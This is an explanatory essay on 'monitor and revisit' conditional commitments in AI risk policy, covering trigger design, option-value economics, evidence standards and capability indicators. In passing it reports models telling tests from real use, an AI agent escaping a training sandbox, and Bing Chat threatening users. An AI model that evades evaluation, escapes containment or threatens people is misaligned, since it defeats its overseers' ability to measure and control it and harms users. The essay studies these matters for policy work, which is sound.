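# Conditional commitments in AI risk policy: writing, monitoring and acting on "monitor and revisit" decisions

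## What a conditional policy commitment consists of

A conditional commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated condition comes true. In AI policy, governments and companies make such promises about dangers that seem plausible but are still unproven, such as a model that could coach an amateur through building a biological weapon or one that could break into company networks on its own. A government facing such a danger has roughly three options. It can restrict the technology now, permit it, or permit it for the time being and promise to watch the evidence and reconsider. The third option is a monitor-and-revisit policy.

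Restricting and permitting both carry risks, a problem that the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an "evidence dilemma". Capabilities grow quickly and evidence about their risks comes in slowly, so early rules may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Whether permitting with a promise to "monitor and revisit" resolves the dilemma depends on what the promise contains, which can range from a great deal to almost nothing.

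### Models, weights, compute and evaluations

Most of these promises concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may no longer be one. A model of this kind is a neural network, a very large set of connected simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. During training, software feeds the network enormous amounts of text, images or other data and adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

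Training a model essentially produces a file of weights. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model or retrain it, for instance to stop it from refusing dangerous requests. So it matters a good deal whether the developer keeps the weights on its own servers or publishes them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, and its developer cannot take the release back.

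Training compute and capability evaluations are two common ways to assess a model. Training compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Regulators like this measure because developers can count it, but it measures an input, and two models with the same compute may differ in what they can do. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluations range from multiple-choice questions about virology to uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well people perform a task with and without the model's help. They measure dangerous capabilities more directly than compute does, but they cost more and their results are not fully conclusive. A model that fails a test may pass it with better prompts or extra tools, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish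 a test from real use.

### The six parts

A complete conditional commitment has six parts:

- an indicator, the quantity or finding that somebody watches;
- a threshold, the value of the indicator at which something is supposed to happen;
- a monitor, the body that measures the indicator and has the access and money to do it;
- a decision-maker, the person or office that rules on whether the indicator has reached the threshold;
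- a response, the action that follows;
- a date by which the monitor must report and the response must take effect.

The indicator and threshold, together with the rule for deciding that the threshold has been reached, make up the trigger.

In a hypothetical case, a government declines to restrict AI models that are good at hacking but makes a conditional promise. The national testing institute keeps 100 simulated company networks and tests how many each new frontier model can breach without human help. It reports the result within 30 days of the model's release. If a model breaches 50 or more, the technology minister certifies the result. Any company selling access to a model with such a score must then check who its customers are within 90 days of the report, under an order that parliament has already approved. Here the indicator is the number of networks breached and the threshold is 50.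 The institute monitors, the minister decides, the identity checks are the response, and the 30-day and 90-day limits are the dates.

A conditional commitment can fail if it lacks an indicator, a threshold or a decision-maker. Without the indicator, the condition is only "if models become dangerously good at hacking", and a minister can go on for years finding that they haven't, while critics point to repeated break-ins. Without the threshold, the institute's published scores can rise gradually from 31 to 44, 58 and 71 without obliging anybody to act. Without the decision-maker, three ministries can each make a decent argument that another should respond to the score of 58, and nobody has the authority to rule on the developer's complaint that the test was unfair.

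If the commitment doesn't specify a response, the minister certifies the 58 and then opens a consultation on what to do about it. The government at least has a fact that everyone agreed beforehand would matter, but the argument over identity checks now happens with a popular product on the market, when it could have happened before any company's product was at stake. If the commitment has everything except a date, the minister can still be considering the matter two years later, and no one can identify when the promise was broken.

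The monitor is probably the worst part to lose, because its absence is hard to notice. If nobody runs the test, a country with a model that would have scored 58 looks the same as a country without one. The promise also looks complete on paper, since it names the institute. An outsider would have to go through budgets and staff lists to discover that the institute has never tested anything.

### Review clauses, sunset clauses, scope thresholds and waiting

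Several ordinary legislative devices resemble a conditional commitment but serve a different purpose. One is the review clause, which requires a rule to be re-examined by a set date, whatever the evidence shows. Review clauses are common enough in EU law that the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Scrutiny Toolbox* includes rolling check-lists of them. Article 112 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires the European Commission to assess once a year whether to amend the Act's lists of high-risk uses and prohibited practices, and to carry out a wider evaluation by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that. The Commission has adopted its first report under the yearly duty.

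Of the six parts, Article 112 has someone to monitor, someone to decide and firm dates. It has no indicator or threshold, and the only response it guarantees is a report. A scheduled review happens even when nobody is paying attention, which is an advantage over a trigger that nobody monitors. But the wider evaluation is not due until August 2028, even if problems start two years earlier.

A sunset clause makes a rule lapse on a set date unless somebody acts to keep it. The British government's bill on retained EU law, the body of EU rules that the UK kept after Brexit, originally provided for whatever remained of that law to lapse at the end of 2023. *Controversial sunset date scrapped from retained EU law bill*, by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, reports that the government moved in May 2023 to replace this clause with a list of about 600 items, under heavy pressure over the volume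 of law and the shortage of time to review it. A harsh default gives people a strong reason to remove it before it takes effect. In AI policy, a sunset clause could apply to a permission, so that an exemption for some class of models would end after two years unless the legislature renewed it, without anyone needing to measure anything.

Scope thresholds cause more confusion, because they often use the same units as triggers. A scope threshold determines who is covered by a rule already in force. For example, a law might require any developer that trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish a safety plan. A company that passes that number takes on a duty that others already have. A trigger brings in a rule that until then applied to nobody, so a law full of FLOP figures may have no trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom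 requested, treats scope thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and recommends that policymakers keep some way of revising the values and even replacing the metric. That is sensible advice about coverage, but it doesn't address what evidence would justify a new restriction.

In plain waiting, a minister might say only that the government will "keep the matter under review". A useful test is whether anybody could later show that the government had broken its word, and with plain waiting nobody could. Monitor-and-revisit policies, including the US government's 2024 decision to leave open-weight models unrestricted, can fall anywhere between plain waiting and a commitment with all six parts.

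### Where the device came from

Anthropic (2023) was the first AI company to publish a framework of this kind. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 19 September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Anthropic (2023) argued in the accompanying announcement that a company that must solve a safety problem before it may build its next model has a commercial reason to solve it, and that if rivals adopted the same rule, competition might become a "race to the top".

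Anthropic had worked with ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous capabilities. A week later the group published its own account of the general scheme. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) has five components, which match the six parts fairly well. "Limits" are the indicator and threshold, "evaluation" is the monitor's work, and "protections" and "response" cover the safeguards the developer must have in place and what it does if it can't provide them. "Accountability", meaning outside scrutiny and orderly changes to the policy, covers part of the decision-maker's role. METR hoped that companies' trial runs would give later regulators tested procedures and experienced people to hire. It did not offer the scheme as a substitute for regulation, and it edited the post a month later after readers worried that people would take it for one.

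*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in May 2024) calls for government policies that trigger automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones, with strict requirements if progress is fast and looser ones if it slows. It proposes that companies make if-then commitments until regulation is ready, naming the safety measures they will take if they find particular dangerous capabilities in their models. Regulators would then draw on the best of these commitments when writing standards for all companies.

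*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, makes the fullest general argument for conditional commitments. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development if necessary to meet that condition. Holden Karnofsky had helped METR develop the idea. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure through her to both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already adopted such commitments.

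In Karnofsky's worked example, the "tripwire" is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. The developer of such a model may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model. Karnofsky adds that in practice this probably means pausing development once warning signs appear.

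Nobody can test for that tripwire directly, since the ideal experiment would have volunteers build and release a weapon. Karnofsky therefore describes substitutes that are progressively easier to run. Novices could attempt laboratory tasks of similar difficulty on a harmless stand-in. A human expert could play a future model over chat, to show where advice helps most. The easiest tests to run are simple question sets, which were the most common kind when he was writing. Answering them is strictly easier than the real task, so a poor score suggests that the model is far from the tripwire, but a good score is weak evidence that it is close. He judged in 2024 that the best models were not close. According to the 2026 safety report by Bengio and colleagues, several developers could no longer rule out in 2025 that they had crossed a capability threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution.

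METR and Karnofsky both stress that conditional commitments are attractive because people who disagree about how near the danger is can sign the same one without first persuading each other. Suppose, for illustration, that testing costs 1 unit and the response costs 100. Someone who puts the chance of the capability appearing at 1 percent expects the commitment to cost 2 units, half of it for testing, and can accept that as a small expense for protection against an unlikely danger. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent expects it to cost 61 units and thinks the safeguards are worth it.

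People who disagree about the size of the risk still have to agree on the test. METR acknowledged that its argument holds only if evaluations are accurate enough to catch real danger without constant false alarms. Bengio and colleagues had warned in *Science* that evaluations can demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so decisions based on them need large safety margins. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent will disagree about how large those margins should be. Karnofsky concedes that the framework probably can't be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent. A conditional commitment makes progress on the dispute without settling it, by narrowing it from whether to restrict AI to where to set the threshold and who runs the test.

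If-then commitments also suit only some dangers. Karnofsky thinks they are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than promising in advance. In a later paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) adds that developers don't need an if-then commitment for a danger they can remove with quick and cheap measures, because they can simply take those measures. He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial likelihood of more than $10 billion, and for safeguards that take long preparation.

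These early proposals include little about dates, which matters less for a company than it seems. A developer that promises not to release a model until its safeguards are ready has tied the promise to its own next step, so late safeguards delay the release. An escape clause loosens this tie by letting the developer withhold the promised response if, for example, less careful competitors are about to overtake it. Both METR and Karnofsky allow for one. When a government has permitted something, other people go on building and releasing models while its officials deliberate, so the government loses nothing by delaying unless its promise includes a deadline.

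## Deciding whether to defer a restriction

A government may be wrong to defer a restriction even if it could write a good conditional commitment. Deferring is worthwhile only if officials will learn something useful in the meantime and will still be able to act on it.

### What waiting buys

The simplest argument for waiting comes from finance. *The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, compares a regulator to a firm with a "real option", which is the right but not the duty to make an investment later. A firm that is unsure of demand may do better to postpone building a factory. A legislature that waits likewise keeps its power to legislate, and it should know more about where the problems are by the time it acts. Rinehart adds that AI is already governed in the meantime, since the US federal level alone has more than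 500 relevant regulations, standards and other governance documents.

Early rules can also restrict the wrong things. To write a sensible rule on AI and biological weapons, a legislator would want to know which steps of production a model helps with, for which weapons and which people, and how to recognise a model that gives such help. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, lists questions of this kind and warns that premature regulation could be ill-conceived and obstruct progress. Some existing rules show signs of this problem. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, criticise the US executive order on AI and the EU's AI Act for using training-compute thresholds without solid evidence. In 2024, the US government left open-weight models unrestricted partly because the evidence was limited.

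But the evidence may not arrive in time. Karnofsky thinks well-grounded answers may not be available until models clearly pose the danger, and by then the risk may already be significant. Risk management in other industries took decades to mature, so a government that waits for a settled science of AI risk could wait a very long time.

### When a decision is hard to undo

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, when they studied whether to build on wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper that year, considered a planner who can't reverse development and doesn't yet know what the wilderness will be worth. If the planner expects to learn more, leaving the land alone has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out.

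*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods. In an example with invented numbers, a resort would earn 4 in the first period and 10 in the second. The wilderness is worth nothing in the first period. In the second, it has a 30 percent chance of being worth 30 and is otherwise worth nothing, and the planner will find out which before that period starts. A planner who considers only averages values the wilderness at 9, prefers the resort at 10, and builds at once for a total of 14. A planner who waits gives up the first 4, then keeps the wilderness if it is worth 30 and builds if it isn't. Waiting is better because it yields 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 on average.

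If A is the second-period value of the wilderness, B that of the resort, and E the average over what might happen, the option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]) = 16 − 10 = 6.

It can't be negative, because choosing after the facts are known is never worse on average than choosing before. Fisher stresses that it depends on the planner both learning something and remaining free to choose. The 6 therefore falls to zero if no news comes, or if somebody else can build the resort during the wait. A government is in roughly the second position when companies can publish model weights while it deliberates.

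This can favour either restriction or delay, because both releases and restrictions can be hard to undo. Publishing weights, like building the resort, cannot be reversed, whereas a government that holds back a release can allow it later. But removing a new agency may take a political battle, and the benefits lost while a ban was in force cannot be recovered. Pindyck (1998) separates the two effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*. Sunk costs of a policy, such as equipment that power stations must install, are a reason to delay it, while lasting damage, such as carbon dioxide that stays in the atmosphere, is a reason to adopt it sooner.

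Whether to defer a restriction depends partly on which would be harder to reverse, the harm or the spending to prevent it. A long-lived pollutant may prove worse than expected, and tighter limits would then take years to bring it down, so the government should be stricter now. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, calls this a "bad-news principle". If the pollutant clears quickly but the equipment to control it lasts for decades, the main risk is spending the money and then learning that the harm is small, which favors waiting. For AI, a sunset clause can make a restriction easier to reverse, but there is no comparable way to reverse the release of model weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

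The option argument can justify waiting a long time. In the basic model of Pindyck's 1998 paper, a policy whose cost is entirely sunk should be adopted only once the damage from pollution reaches some multiple of the level at which ordinary cost-benefit analysis would approve it. With a discount rate of 4 percent, no trend in the damage and annual volatility of 20 percent, his formula gives a multiple of exactly 2. That result depends on delay doing little harm, which holds for emissions because a few more months add little to what is already in the air. In AI, the one release that matters could happen in those few months. Even for climate change, Pindyck's later survey found no clear answer on the overall effect of irreversibility. Several models supported less abatement early on, while those with catastrophes supported earlier action only if pollution itself made the catastrophe much more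 likely.

### Where the learning comes from

Two economic models of AI give opposite advice, largely because they make different assumptions about how society learns. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) assumes that society learns about the risk as time passes, however little it uses the technology, and that some sectors that adopt it won't be able to switch back after a disaster. The best path in this model is therefore to adopt gradually and speed up only once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. Adoption should generally be slower when the technology improves faster, because the damage it could do grows with its capabilities. Where regulators can't tailor rules to every sector, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that keeping the technology out of the most harm-prone sectors until the risk has fallen may help.

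Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harms come to light only through use. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 per period and may do damage of 5, and the planner weights the second period at 0.9. Without learning, the planner should permit the technology only if the chance of damage is below 20 percent. If full use reveals the truth and the planner can then withdraw the technology, that limit rises to about 32 percent. When adoption is irreversible, there is again reason for caution, though a small initial rollout can still be worthwhile.

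Gans was mostly thinking of job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument works well for harms that are hard to study before people use a product. It is much weaker for a model that might help someone make a pathogen, because there "learning by doing" could mean learning from an attack. Laboratory evaluations are imperfect, but they can detect some of that danger before release. A restriction also has to be justified by what people learn from it, and Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, bases the case for a pause on learning during that time. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) adds the complication that nobody knows beforehand how productive safety research will be.

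### The dispute over evidence-based policy

Bommasani and colleagues argued in September 2024 that "highly committal" policy should rest on a high standard of evidence about the risks it addresses. They were writing during the fight over SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from frontier models. The group wanted research on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines. They also asked for early-warning systems that combine laboratory tests with reports of real misuse.

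Their most interesting proposal was a "blueprint" that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with possible policy responses. The AI newsletter Transformer pointed out that this closely resembles if-then commitments and has the same appeal for people who disagree about the odds. It also argued that people who sincerely want evidence-based regulation should offer concrete triggers for action, and that refusing to do so is a reason to doubt someone's motives.

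Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) object in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar for action can keep the evidence from being gathered at all. Companies hold much of this evidence and choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers advise firms not to let engineers put dangers in writing, because an opposing attorney might find the document. A clean record may also be weak evidence of safety, as with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth launch.

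Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries' campaigns of delay. They criticize Bommasani and colleagues for not disclosing that five of the seventeen signatories had ties to for-profit companies. Readers should know about such ties, but they don't make the argument wrong. The tobacco comparison is imperfect because some leaders of AI companies publicize the risks of their own technology, though perhaps for selfish reasons, as AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* acknowledges.

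Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. They concede that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, although not always a decisive one, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules. They list 15 measures that would produce evidence, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. By their count, the UK and the US each had only one of these fully in place in February 2025, a government AI institute.

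Supporters of the evidence-first position can reply that they never asked for inaction. Bommasani and colleagues favoured more transparency and suggested a registry of capable models. But they wanted further study of which models to cover and how much developers should have to disclose, since reporting also costs money. Casper and colleagues answer that a badly placed reporting threshold only gives some companies extra paperwork. They also find the 2024 proposals too vague, because they give regulators no particular role and set milestones that existing reports had arguably already met.

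Another objection is that reporting rules lead to stricter ones. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the reported information persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow. This reply is somewhat incomplete, because agencies can misuse powers as well as information. Bullock (2026), who favours building up government capacity, admits that a libertarian may see it as giving the government a tool and trusting agencies not to invent reasons to use it.

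Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting rules. A legislature can abolish a rule that proves to be an unnecessary nuisance, but nobody can go back and collect records that companies never kept. Casper and colleagues are less helpful on when the evidence would be good enough to justify a substantive restriction. The blueprint was at least an attempt to answer that question, and it can't work without the reporting rules. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, come close to combining the two positions. They would avoid heavy regulation for now while building the state's ability to regulate later, and warn that starting only once the risks are unmistakable will probably be too late.

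### A worked comparison

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that ability. Suppose a technology has a 20 percent chance of causing serious harm that would cost 100 units, and a restriction costing 12 units would fully prevent it. Restricting now costs 12 units for certain, while never restricting costs 0.2 × 100 = 20 units on average.

Let q be the chance that, if the danger is real, the government detects it and acts in time. A government that defers pays nothing if the technology is harmless. If it is dangerous, the government pays 12 with probability q and suffers the full 100 otherwise. The expected cost of deferring is therefore

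0.2 × [12q + 100(1 − q)] = 20 − 17.6q.

Deferring costs less than restricting now only if q is above 8/17.6, or about 0.45. Here q is the probability that the trigger fires, the monitor detects it, and the response follows. If these three steps are independent and equally reliable, each must work about 77 percent of the time.

| Policy | q | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never restrict | 0 | 20.0 |
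| Defer, each link works 70% of the time | 0.34 | 14.0 |
| Restrict now | – | 12.0 |
| Defer, each link works 80% of the time | 0.51 | 11.0 |
| Defer, every link always works | 1 | 2.4 |

With perfect detection and response, deferring saves 9.6 units compared with restricting now, which is the option value in this example. If each link works 80 percent of the time, the saving falls to about 1 unit. At 70 percent, deferring is worse than restricting now. The table also gives a rough value for the measures that Casper and colleagues recommend. For a government that is going to defer anyway, raising each link from 70 to 80 percent is worth about 3 units.

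The calculation leaves out a good deal, and most of the omissions flatter deferral:

- It has no false alarms. If the trigger would also fire in 10.5 percent of the cases where the technology is harmless, the advantage at 80 percent per link disappears.
- Monitoring is free. A monitoring budget of 1 unit would use up nearly all of the same advantage.
- Delay loses none of the restriction's benefit. If 20 units of harm occurred before even a timely response took hold, q would have to exceed 0.59, or about 84 percent per link.
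- The restriction costs 12 whenever it comes. A later one might cost less because officials can aim it better, or more because people have come to rely on the product.

The assumption of independence, by contrast, probably overstates the cost of deferring, because a government that funds a good monitor is likely to be better at responding too. In the extreme case, where the three links always succeed or fail together, 70 percent reliability gives a q of 0.7 and reduces the cost of deferring to 7.7.

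The comparison also treats a restriction as permanent. Suppose laboratory research could settle the question while the restriction was in force, and a third of the 12 units fell in that period. Restricting first and lifting the rule if the technology proved safe would lose 4 units for certain and have a 20 percent chance of losing another 8, for an expected loss of 5.6. Deferral would need about 94 percent reliability at each link to do better. So if tests can find the danger before release, a short restriction may be a better way to learn whether the technology is safe than permitting it for a period.

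### Choosing between the three

With p for the chance of harm, H for its size and C for the cost of the restriction, deferring beats restricting now when

q > (pH − C) / [p(H − C)].

The required reliability rises quickly as harm becomes more likely. With H at 100 and C at 12, each of the three links must work about 61 percent of the time if the chance of harm is 15 percent, and about 95 percent of the time if it is 50 percent. People who disagree about the chance of harm will therefore disagree about how reliable a monitoring system must be before waiting is acceptable.

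Deferring is better when real evidence is likely to arrive during the wait, the restriction would be expensive or hard to reverse, and the response would still work after the trigger fired. Officials should estimate q from the staff, test access and legal powers they already have or have firmly funded. To decide how early to set the trigger, they also need to compare how long a response takes with how fast the danger could spread.

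Restricting at once is better when the expected harm outweighs the restriction's drawbacks and q is too low to make up for it. The clearest case is an open-weight release that could do great damage, because the weights can't be recalled if the trigger fires after publication. The case for restricting is even stronger if researchers can study the danger without a release and the rule will lapse or be easy to lift.

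Permitting the technology makes sense when even a working conditional commitment would save less than it costs to run. If the chance of harm in the example were 1 percent, deferring with links that work 80 percent of the time would save only about 0.45 units, so a monitoring programme that cost 1 unit would not be worth running. Permitting it also makes sense when existing law can handle the harms or people can put them right cheaply afterwards. A government with no working monitor and no means of responding has a q close to zero, so if it defers, it should expect the same cost as if it never restricted the technology.

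## Writing a trigger and setting it early enough

A trigger is only useful if it fires while a response can still prevent the harm. Officials usually can't test for the danger directly, so they have to pick an indicator that rises with it and a threshold low enough to leave time for the whole response.

### Choosing what to measure

Training compute is the easiest indicator to collect, since even an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran. But it is becoming less useful. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both laws on frontier models, set their thresholds at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. These thresholds determine which rules apply, but a trigger written in FLOP would become outdated in the same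 way.

In December 2026 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, and often much less. Some of these models had pushed the frontier forward, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure covers later training stages as well as the first, though a reader replied that the largest Claude models may still exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Better algorithms account for most of the recent gains. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

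Anthropic has urged regulators since June 2026 to lower the training-compute threshold to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently. A lower threshold would help only for a while. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a tenfold cut would offset about two years of that decline. A developer can also stay under the threshold without lying, by spending more on experiments and better training data so that the final run is smaller.

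Capability tests require access to the model and, in subjects like virology, expertise that few people have. Developers test their own models, and outside groups or government institutes can test them if the developer gives them access. A developer can get a reassuring score by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. Once every new model passes a test, the test no longer separates the dangerous models from the rest. The research group Epoch AI partly addresses this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. The index measures general ability, though, so it is a rough guide to any particular danger.

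Incident reports record things that really happened, and they suit dangers that appear first in small, survivable forms. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). But companies can keep incidents quiet, and incident counts grow with the number of users even if each use is as safe as before.

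A low count is weak evidence about rare events. Suppose attacks happen at random, and a monitor that detects every attack sees none in a year. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as 3 a year. If the monitor detects only a third of attacks, the true rate could be as high as 9 a year.

The policymaking runway is the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it. It doesn't measure how dangerous the capability is. Anyone with enough hardware can test open models, but closed models are harder to test because companies hold back their best ones for a while. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, its strongest released model scored 179.4, and an unreleased one from November 2026 scored 186.3. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, cites an Epoch estimate that the frontier advances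 by 16.6 points a year. At that rate, the 6.9-point difference would equal about five months of progress. Anthropic's unreleased models gained 10.5 points between August and November, and at that pace the difference would equal about two months. An official who can see internal models therefore has a somewhat longer runway than one who has to wait for releases.

Runway estimates are averages over past models, so one strong open release can shorten the gap and suddenly make the estimates outdated. A developer of open models can also make the gap look smaller than it is by training on material that resembles the tests.

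Marginal risk is closest to what policymakers care about, but it takes the most work to measure because it requires a trial with a comparison group. It also depends heavily on the baseline. If each year's models raise an amateur's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the year before, comparing each model with its predecessor will give a marginal risk of 2 points every year, even though the amateur's chance rises by 10 points over five years. A developer that wants a low figure can compare its model with whatever its rivals already sell. The trigger should therefore specify a fixed baseline, such as what a person could do in 2023 with textbooks and a search engine.

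### The template in the NTIA report

The US government has published one fairly concrete sketch of a trigger. In a 2024 report on open-weight models, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring them. The report's *Appendix* is a template for that monitoring. It addresses the risk that AI models let more people and smaller teams make a weapon, which would make a malicious person inside the country more likely to build and use one.

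The template has two indicators with four levels each. One is how much specialised knowledge a person needs to make the weapon with the model's help: a doctorate, a master's degree, a bachelor's degree or a hobbyist's experience, or only what an average adult knows. The other is where that person can get the materials, ranging from a heavily regulated specialist supplier to a local store. Evaluators would first try to get dangerous help from leading open and closed models. Subject experts would then judge how much the models add, including whether they suggest materials that are easier to buy than the usual ones.

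A grid gives possible responses for each combination of levels. 0 means doing nothing, 1 means restricting certain classes of models, 2 means restricting materials, and 3 means putting security controls on the fine-tuning (further training by customers) of closed models with sensitive data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
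| Local store or internet | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialist supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialist supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialist supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In the web version, the list of responses is numbered from 1 to 4, starting with "Do nothing", but the grid counts from 0. A reader who matches the numbers directly will misread "1" as doing nothing and "2" as restricting models. NTIA's example shows the correct reading. If someone with a master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon with materials from a supplier under no legal restrictions, the cell contains "1 or 2", and NTIA explains that the government should consider restricting either models or materials.

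The grid makes reasonable sense when read correctly. Restricting models is the only option in just two of the sixteen cells, and in both the materials are already heavily regulated, so regulating them further would gain little. Restricting models does not appear in any cell where only someone with a doctorate could make the weapon, perhaps because such a person needs the least help.

The template is incomplete as a trigger, though. NTIA presents it as an illustration of how decisions might work and says it does not intend to suggest specific thresholds. Ten of the cells offer a choice of responses with no rule for choosing. The template sets no dates and doesn't name the responsible agency, which "may or may not decide to recommend" any of the responses. It is also unclear what would establish that a person with a master's degree "can" make the weapon, such as whether one success in a hundred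 attempts would count.

An agency could turn the example cell into a real trigger by specifying the test, the threshold and the response. It might recruit 60 people with master's degrees in biology and give them eight weeks and an internet connection to complete a harmless task of similar difficulty, with half of them also using the model. If at least six more people succeed with the model than without it, the trigger fires, and a named official has 60 days to choose between restricting models and restricting materials. These numbers are invented, and experts would argue about each of them, but they could do so before anyone knew the result.

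### Proof of danger or proof of safety

Suppose only four more people succeed with the model. That is below the threshold, but a trial with 60 people is too small to rule out a true effect well above it. Whether the trigger fires then depends on the burden of proof. The model stays unrestricted if the evidence has to show danger, but is restricted if the trigger fires unless the evidence rules danger out. If the trigger doesn't specify which rule applies, whoever is in office when the results arrive will have to choose, under pressure from company lobbyists and alarmed scientists.

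Evidence about biological weapons has been in what Anthropic calls a "zone of ambiguity" for some time. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that its preset capability levels had turned out "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't make a strong case that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the matter, and those results were also ambiguous.

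Anthropic added the safeguards to its own models anyway. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. But the evidence was ambiguous, and failing to rule out danger was a weak argument to people who had never agreed to that standard. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Agreeing on a test in advance was supposed to be the main attraction of if-then commitments, but it doesn't help much unless people also agree on what an unclear result means.

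The best public example of an unclear result is a trial with 153 novices, which Hong and colleagues (2026) describe in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers randomly assigned them to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. About 5 percent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with about 7 percent of the internet group, but the difference was not significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

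This trial would not fire a trigger under a rule that requires proof of danger, but it probably would under one that requires proof of safety. So few people in either group finished that a rough 95 percent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point improvement would nearly double the success rate.

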